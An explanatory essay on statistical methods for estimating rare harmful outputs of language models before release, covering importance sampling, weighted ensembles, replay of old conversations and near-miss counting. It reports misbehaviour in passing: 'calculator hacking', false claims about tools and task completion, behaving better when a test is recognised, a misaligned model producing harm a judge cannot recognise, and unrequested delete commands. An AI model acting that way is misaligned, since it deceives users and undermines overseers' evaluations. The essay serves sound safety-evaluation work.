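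Suppose a model can give two harmful answers to a request. It gives answer A with probability 2 in 100,000 and answer B with probability 8 in 100,000, for a total of 1 in 10,000. The sampler gives A 10% of the time and B 40%. The weight is 0.00002/0.1 = 0.0002 for A and 0.00008/0.4 = 0.0002 for B. Among 100 responses from the sampler, about 50 are harmful, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.0002/100, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is 10% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about a million responses for the same precision.

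This sampler is ideal because it produces A and B in the same proportions as the original model. Real samplers do much worse. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer responses than plain sampling, and say that 500 responses can be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request, which is a weak check for rare failures. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting a harmful response, its samples will contain none 37% of the time, and they left such requests out of the comparison. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to confirm with any practical amount of plain sampling.

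### When the sampler misses a kind of failure

Suppose the sampler in the example gives answer A 49.9% of the time and answer B only 0.1%. It still produces harmful answers half the time, so it looks just as useful. But the weight of A is now 0.00004 and the weight of B is 0.08. A run of 100 responses has a 90% chance of containing no B, and the estimate is then about 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the true value. If one B appears, the estimate is about eight times too high. The average over many runs is still correct, but a developer who does one run will usually get an underestimate. The developer can't detect the error from a run with no B, because its roughly 50 harmful responses all have the same small weight.

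Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, give the formula for this error. With n responses, the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the true probability is

(1/n) × [(1 + χ²)/G − 1],

where G is the share of the sampler's responses that are harmful. The quantity χ² measures how badly the sampler's mix of harmful responses matches the model's own. It is zero for the ideal sampler and about 319 for the poor one. For a standard error of 10%, the ideal sampler needs 100 responses and the poor one about 64,000.

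PosteriorBench tests how well samplers match a model's own rare responses. Xun and colleagues collected 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They looked for seven behaviours that a simple text search can find, such as swearing or mentioning goblins, so there were no judging errors. They built 21 tasks from these, with event rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They then compared existing methods for building a sampler, including a version of Angell and colleagues' method.

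No method was accurate while using little compute. The low-compute methods stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. Training a sampler on real examples of the behaviour matched their accuracy after about a million runs, but finding those examples requires the plain sampling that the method is meant to avoid. Samplers like those of Angell and colleagues qualified on 12 of the 21 tasks, meaning they produced the behaviour in at least 10% of responses. Whether they qualified depended more on which behaviour was being sampled than on how rare it was.

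Xun and colleagues also used each sampler to estimate the rate of the behaviour from 960 responses. The better low-compute methods were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. The best trained sampler was wrong by a factor of about four, or slightly less after a further adjustment, but building it took roughly 4 million runs of the model. For a single estimate, plain sampling would have been the better use of those runs, because 4 million plain responses would include about 40 cases of a 1-in-100,000 event, enough to estimate its rate to within about 16%.

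Of the 4,968 samplers that qualified, only 1,394 matched the model well enough for 960 responses to suffice by Xun and colleagues' estimate, and these were accurate. Most of the others underestimated the rate, as in the example with answers A and B. A developer who relied on one of these underestimates would base the release decision on a rate that is too low, even though the method is unbiased in theory.

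### Estimators that keep the original model

Weighted ensemble sampling does not need a separate sampler. Physicists have used it since the 1990s to simulate rare molecular events, and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies it to text. The developer starts many responses at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to turn harmful, copies those in the more likely groups and drops some of the others. It then adjusts the responses' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

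Suppose the developer starts 100 responses with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them begin to look dangerous. The developer replaces these two with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and cuts the other 98 to 50, each with a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. If five of the 50 dangerous copies end in a harmful answer and none of the other responses do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. Without the copying, both dangerous responses would probably have ended harmlessly, and the estimate would have been zero.

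The estimate is unbiased however the developer groups the responses, but its precision depends heavily on the grouping. Liu and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, with a toxic continuation as the rare event. For the main prompt, the event rate was about 1 in 80,000. Compared with plain sampling, the best grouping, which used the model's internal activity, was about twice as efficient, and grouping by the current toxicity score was only 0.38 times as efficient. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of the estimates across 40 runs was larger than the event rate, so one run could be far off.

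In the same results, Angell and colleagues' method performed worse than in their own tests. Its estimates varied more between runs than those from plain sampling would have, which implies an efficiency of about 0.6 instead of 10 to 20. Rival researchers ran this comparison on a different model and task, so it doesn't refute the original claim, but it suggests that developers shouldn't assume the efficiency gain will carry over to a new model.

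Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In their main results for Llama, weighted ensemble sampling came closer to the reference rates than Angell and colleagues' method or Twisted SMC, which learns which partial responses to favour. But these events were common, with rates between 1 in 400 and 1 in 26. For disinformation requests, which had a rate of 2.6%, the average of five weighted ensemble runs differed from the reference rate by 14%. Five runs of plain sampling of the same size would produce about 133 harmful responses, so their estimate would have a standard error of only 9%.

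The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. After Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old responses, the best ensemble estimates were within about 2% of the reference rate. Estimates from the two methods with separate samplers were about 60% too low, because those samplers had concentrated on responses that met the old definition. Reusing old samples is valuable because developers often learn what to look for only after testing, as OpenAI did with sycophancy.

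*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies rare events caused by random inputs rather than random outputs. Its models always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of one), and the rare event is that they choose a particular token. The method splits one very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps. For instance, nine steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give a total probability of 1 in a billion. At each step, the method keeps the cases closest to the event and generates new ones near them. It searches activations, the numbers inside the model, rather than texts.

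Parulekar and Liu tested the new method on transformers (the usual design for language models) with one, two and four layers, at event rates from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Two earlier methods that search among texts often returned zero for the rarest events. A third, which also works on activations, tended to overestimate. The new method was usually the most accurate when the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the method that tended to overestimate did better.

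For a decision about severe harm, penalizing underestimates more heavily makes more sense, and a developer should choose that penalty before seeing the results. Parulekar and Liu say their method can't certify a model as safe. The activations it finds may not correspond to any text a user could type, and the tests used random token sequences instead of natural prompts.

| Work | Main models | Event rates in the main tests | Compared with |
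|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Five small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B | Reliable checks only down to about 1 in 10,000 | Plain sampling |
| Activation-space sampling | Transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | Three earlier estimators (ITGIS, MHIS and QLD) |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | TinyStories-33M, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | About 1 in 80,000 for stories, 1 in 400 to 1 in 26 for harmful requests to Llama | Plain sampling, Twisted SMC, importance sampling |
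| PosteriorBench | Qwen3.5-0.8B | About 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 | Existing samplers, tested against known answers |

None of these tests combined a leading model, a severe harm and a very low rate. Xun and colleagues tried the low-compute methods on two models of about 30 billion parameters, but the samplers still matched the models' own responses poorly. Some methods also need access that developers have to their own models but outside evaluators often lack. Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, and the best version of weighted ensemble sampling needs its internal activity.

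### The automatic judge

Angell and colleagues' main test produced more than 3 million plain responses per model, too many for people to read, so another model judged them. If that judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless responses, a request that never produces a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 samples. Judging errors could therefore account for much of a result like Llama's 74.0%.

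The figures for Olmo-3-7B suggest that false flags don't account for most of Llama's 74 percentage points. The judge flagged at least one response to only 17.9% of Olmo's requests, so if false flags are spread evenly, its false-positive rate on Olmo's responses is at most about 1 in 51,000. If the rate is similar for Llama, false flags account for at most 18 of the 74 points. But for harms that occur once in a million responses, even that false-positive rate would make the estimate about 20 times too high.

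Importance sampling can magnify these mistakes. In the earlier example, the original model refuses almost every time and the sampler refuses half the time, so each refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 100 sampled responses as harmful, that error adds 2/100 to the estimate, which is 200 times the true elicitation probability. A developer should therefore have people read the flagged responses with the largest weights, because these largely determine the estimate and there may be few of them.

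The judge can also miss harmful responses. If it catches only half, the estimate is half the true value, as with incomplete monitoring after release. Angell and colleagues add that a capable misaligned model might produce harmful responses the judge can't recognise.

### Long tasks

These experiments mostly measure single responses, many of them short, such as the PosteriorBench tasks, which stop at 50 tokens. When Xun and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens and used a judge to look for encouragement of suicide or false claims of having a body, every method did worse. One reason is that small mismatches between the sampler and the model add up over the tokens. The number of responses needed grows roughly as e^D, where D is the total mismatch. If each of an agent's 1,000 steps adds 0.01 to D, D reaches 10 and the developer needs about 22,000 times as many runs as with a perfect match.

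Agents also depend on things outside the model. A website may change between runs, and a user's next message depends on the agent's last one. Angell and colleagues suggest simulating the user, but the estimate then depends on how accurate the simulation is. The runs can also be slow. If a task takes an hour, 10,000 runs take more than a year of computing time, though the developer can do many at once. The runs also need reliable isolation, as other internal tests of agents do.

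### From a harmful output to a harm

Forecasting harm from an elicitation probability also requires estimating how often people will send the prompt, act on the response and succeed in causing harm. Suppose the full service gives a billion responses and one in a million contains dangerous instructions, or 1,000 in total. The developer should expect one case of serious harm if one recipient in 1,000 uses the instructions to cause it, and 100 cases if one in 10 does. Sampling the model can't determine which fraction is closer to the truth, because the fraction depends on the users and on how much the instructions add to what they could already do.

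The measured outputs may also be poor indicators of danger. Jones and colleagues' fixed sentences and keywords are easy to count, but a response can contain the right keyword and still be useless in practice. Other responses are dangerous only in combination. For example, a judge reading one response at a time could have approved Claude's answer to each small task in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

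## Borrowing evidence from earlier models and near misses

Sampling a model shows how it responds to chosen prompts, but not which prompts users will send. A developer with an older model in service already has millions of real prompts and a record of failures and near misses. These data can provide evidence that a cohort of 10,000 can't, as long as the new model and its users are similar enough to the old ones.

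### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces Deployment Simulation, in which a new model answers messages that users sent to an earlier one. The users never see the new answers, so a bad answer harms nobody. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

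1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep everything before each message and remove everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of responses that the grader flags as the forecast.
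5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The main test used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 categories. Eleven were types of forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The table gives five of the results, as rates per 100,000 responses.

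| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the forecasts in the table without seeing the outcomes, but not entirely before the release.

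Across this test and retrospective tests on earlier releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and OpenAI says the largest errors were roughly ten times that. For forbidden content, Williams and colleagues compared replay with one of OpenAI's existing tests, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the existing test did so in seven. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and replay got all four right.

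Replay did less well against a simple forecast of no change. For GPT-5.4, it was closer than that forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours replay, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and a developer can't know beforehand which categories these will be.

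The method's best and worst results both involved calculator hacking, in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic over these releases. When they later replayed older conversations with GPT-5.1, their automatic search found it, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. But this is one fairly common behaviour, and they found it in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, the method's forecast for the same behaviour was too low by a factor of 21.

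To find the cause of such errors, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' requests were unchanged, so any difference from the measured rates had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects that its test software generated responses differently from the live service, and says it has fixed this.

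Replay also avoids the problem that a model may behave better when it recognises an artificial test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of replayed ones and 99% to 100% of those from conventional evaluations as tests.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that change. An unreleased model with access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and past tool results, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

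### How rare a fault replay can find

For the rule of three, the relevant n is about 200,000, the number of GPT-5.2 conversations that Williams and colleagues used to make their forecasts, with one new response to each. OpenAI accordingly says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total, but about 700,000 of these were conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release, used to check the forecasts.

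Even at that rate, the replay would contain no cases 37% of the time. If the grader would catch every case but finds none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000 responses. A service that gives a billion responses could still produce 15,000 harmful ones.

The limit is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find any new kind that occurred at least ten times in the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. They found none, but allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only those more common than about 1 in 35,000.

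More computing power lowers these limits, but slowly. To have a 95% chance of including a fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer would need to replay 30 million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, a form of importance sampling. Oversampling wouldn't help with faults that arise only when people use the new model in new ways, since the old conversations don't include those uses. The sample also left out business customers, programmers who connect their own software to the model, and conversations with attached files.

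### Who checked the method

OpenAI developed the method and tested it on its own models with private data, so outsiders can't repeat the main test. It also used its own GPT-5 to grade the responses, which is a particular concern because the forecast and the measured rate both depend on that grader. If GPT-5 misses half of all dangerous answers both before and after release, the forecast looks accurate although both figures are half the true rate. The team is candid, however, about results that count against the method. After seeing the outcomes, it found and corrected a copying error that had favoured replay over the no-change guess.

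Outsiders can run a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to have published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with three GPT-5-series models. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

The follow-up by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, covered five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the measured rate. For six behaviours connected with agents' work, such as promising to carry on with a task in the background, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest, probably because the old conversations rarely involve tools. Sheahan and Carroll use the rule of three to show that 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs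 0.003% of the time. An outside auditor could use public chat data to look for common conversational faults, but not to certify an agent.

### What a predecessor's record can support

A developer might also argue that the old model served a huge number of people safely and that the new one is an improvement. An assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference to test how much confidence in the new model this argument justifies. Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others developed the method for safety-critical software, and Bishop and colleagues used it to plan the growth of driverless fleets. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains how the assessor updates every prior that fits a few stated beliefs and reports the worst result.

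*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to a new system that replaces an old one. Suppose a developer is 99% confident, from the old assistant's record, that its harm rate was at most 1 in a million. The developer is also 90% confident that the new assistant is no worse, and has no other beliefs about the new assistant. The 1% doubt about the old assistant might not overlap with the 10% doubt about the new one being no worse, so the developer can only be 89% sure that the new rate is at most 1 in a million.

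The worst case puts this 89% on a rate of exactly 1 in a million, y, and the other 11% on some higher rate, z. After n clean exposures, the average harm rate is

[0.89 × y(1 − y)^n + 0.11 × z(1 − z)^n] / [0.89 × (1 − y)^n + 0.11 × (1 − z)^n].

Before the cohort has used the assistant, the worst z is 1, meaning that the assistant harms everyone, and the average is 11%. After a month without harm among 10,000 users, the worst z is about 1 in 9,500, and the worst-case average is 1 in 187,000. At a much higher rate, someone would probably have been harmed during the month, and a much lower rate would add little to the average. The table shows how much the worst-case average depends on the developer's confidence in the new model.

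| Confidence that the new assistant is no worse | Worst-case average harm rate after the clean month | People harmed among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 573,000 | 2,100 |
| 90% | 1 in 187,000 | 6,400 |
| 50% | 1 in 34,000 | 36,000 |

All three results are better than the average of 1 in 10,002 from the uniform prior, so the old record helps. But a longer clean record could never bring the worst case below 1 in a million, because the developer's stated beliefs allow for that rate. If the developer's confidence in the improvement were no greater than its 1% doubt about the old model, the method would give no useful limit.

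*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that the worst prior also depends on the question. Suppose the developer wants the probability that the new rate is above 1 in a million. With the prior from the example, a clean month lowers it from 11% to 4%. But if the prior puts that 11% on a rate just above 1 in a million, a clean month is almost no evidence against it, and the probability stays at 11%. A developer who reused the example's prior for this question would be too optimistic.

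### When the successor is different

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old model's estimated harm rates as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new model is certainly no worse.

Suppose the old agent had a 50% chance of containing a flaw that ruined one task in 10, and otherwise had no flaw. If the new agent has the same chance of containing the flaw, and the flaw would still ruin one task in 10, then 100 tasks without a failure practically rule it out. But the developer may have made the flaw rarer without removing it, which would also make it harder to detect. If the flaw now ruins one task in 100, an agent that has it still has a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure. After 100 such tasks, the probability that the new agent has the flaw is 27%.

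New models are also often worse than their predecessors in some respect. The 13 large changes in forbidden content come from 27 comparisons between consecutive GPT-5-series models, nine for each new release. The newer model had the higher measured rate in 14 of the 27 comparisons, including eight of the 13 large changes. Given this record, a developer would need specific evidence before claiming 90% confidence that a new model is no worse in a given category.

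Greater capability weakens the argument further, because it can turn a harmless flaw into a dangerous one. Bishop and colleagues mention the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose control system was certain to destroy it. Part of the software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked safely. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed faster, which produced a number too large for the old code to handle. Similarly, an agent that could only draft emails may have done little damage by ignoring instructions one time in 1,000. The same rate would be far more dangerous in a successor that can run a company's servers.

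The objection is strongest for misuse, as it was for the successively larger versions of GPT-2. An earlier model's record is most useful when the developer has made a narrow change and the new model has the same tools, users and abilities.

Even thorough assessments of a new system can be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. It too was a new version of an aircraft with a long record, and its new flight-control software contributed to two crashes less than five months apart. Conservative Bayesian inference spares an assessor from specifying details of a prior that nobody can justify, but its conclusions can still be wrong if the assessor has misplaced confidence in the few beliefs it starts from.

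### Counting near misses

A precursor is an event that can lead to harm, and a near miss is a precursor that doesn't. Suppose an agent sometimes issues a command to delete files that nobody asked it to delete. A permission check nearly always stops the command, but occasionally fails. If every harm of this kind begins with such a command, the harm rate is

p = u × v,

where u is the rate of precursors per exposure and v is the chance that a precursor becomes a harm. Let the exposure be one user over one month, and let u and v both be 1 in 1,000, so that p is 1 in a million.

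A cohort of 10,000 would then produce about ten unwanted delete commands, with only a 1% chance of an actual loss of files. Ten events give a rough estimate of u, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540, but very little information about v. If the check stops all ten commands, the exact upper bound on its failure rate is 26%, about 260 times the true value.

Multiplying the two estimates doesn't tighten the bound. The observed precursor rate is 10/10,000, and the rule of three gives a bound of 3/10 on v. Their product is 3/10,000, the same bound the developer would get by ignoring the near misses and counting 10,000 users without harm. The number of precursors always cancels, so near misses improve the bound only if the developer has other evidence about v.

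For a permission check, that evidence is easy to get. The developer can send 3,000 unwanted delete commands to a copy of the system. If the check stops them all, v is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The 95% upper bound on u, given ten precursors, is 17 in 10,000. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 1.7 in a million with at least 90% confidence, about 180 times lower than the bound from the cohort alone. The 3,000 commands must be as varied as real ones, because repeating the same ten commands 300 times each would be closer to ten tests than to 3,000.

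The developer can't measure v this way when v depends on how people respond. If the precursor is a dangerous medical answer, v is the chance that the user follows it and comes to harm, and no ethical experiment can measure that. Incident records are a poor substitute. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that there were 4 million badly handled self-harm conversations in 2025, and they found four harms in news reports. Those figures would put v at one in a million if the news had covered every harm, but at one in 1,000 if it had covered only one harm in 1,000.

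Even when v is unknown, a developer can use precursors to detect a change between versions. By the earlier formula for a known background rate, the developer needs about 8,000 users for a good chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of a 1-in-1,000 precursor, and 8 million for the 1-in-a-million harm. With a cohort of 10,000, the developer can therefore check whether a new version issues twice as many unwanted commands, but can infer a change in harm from this only if v stays the same. If the new version issues half as many such commands but each is ten times as likely to get past the permission check, the harm rate is five times as high.

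Driverless-car companies face the same uncertainty. Bishop and colleagues describe near misses and handovers to a human driver as "leading indicators", which suggest how safe a car will be before there are enough accidents to count, and say that a major concern is how these indicators relate to actual safety. In aviation, regulators require airlines to report severe incidents as well as accidents so that investigators can analyse them, and accident rates have fallen for decades. Better aircraft and training must also have contributed, so the decline doesn't show how much reporting helped.

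A log of near misses must also record what kind of event each one was. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* finds that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to interpret the data cautiously, if the records count a system's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers. In the agent's log, an entry with only the words "command blocked" could mean that the check prevented a disaster or that it stopped a harmless task.

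### Which harms each kind of evidence reaches

Replay works best for frequent conversational faults. At the rate in the table, false claims about tools would appear about 400 times in 200,000 replayed responses, enough to compare two versions before anyone uses the new one. Replay is less useful for faults that build up over many messages, because each test covers a single response. The sycophancy in the April 2025 GPT-4o update might well have shown up in single responses, but OpenAI would still have needed a grader or an automatic search that treated it as a fault.

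Near misses can extend the evidence on rare accidents the furthest, but only if the accident has a visible precursor and the developer can test the remaining safeguards separately. A predecessor's record can also support a claim that the rate is low, if the change between models is small. Near misses can't reveal a flaw that leads straight to harm with no earlier sign. Replaying conversations would reveal such a flaw only if it shows up in a response and the developer replays enough of them.

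Deliberate misuse is the hardest case. If one conversation in 10 million is a serious attempt to plan an attack, a replay of 200,000 conversations has a 2% chance of including one. Even if it does, the attacker wrote that message for the old model and might ask a more capable one for something else. Blocked requests are a kind of near miss. They can show that some users are willing to cause harm, but not how many would succeed by rewording the request. They also leave out attackers who are waiting for the wider release.
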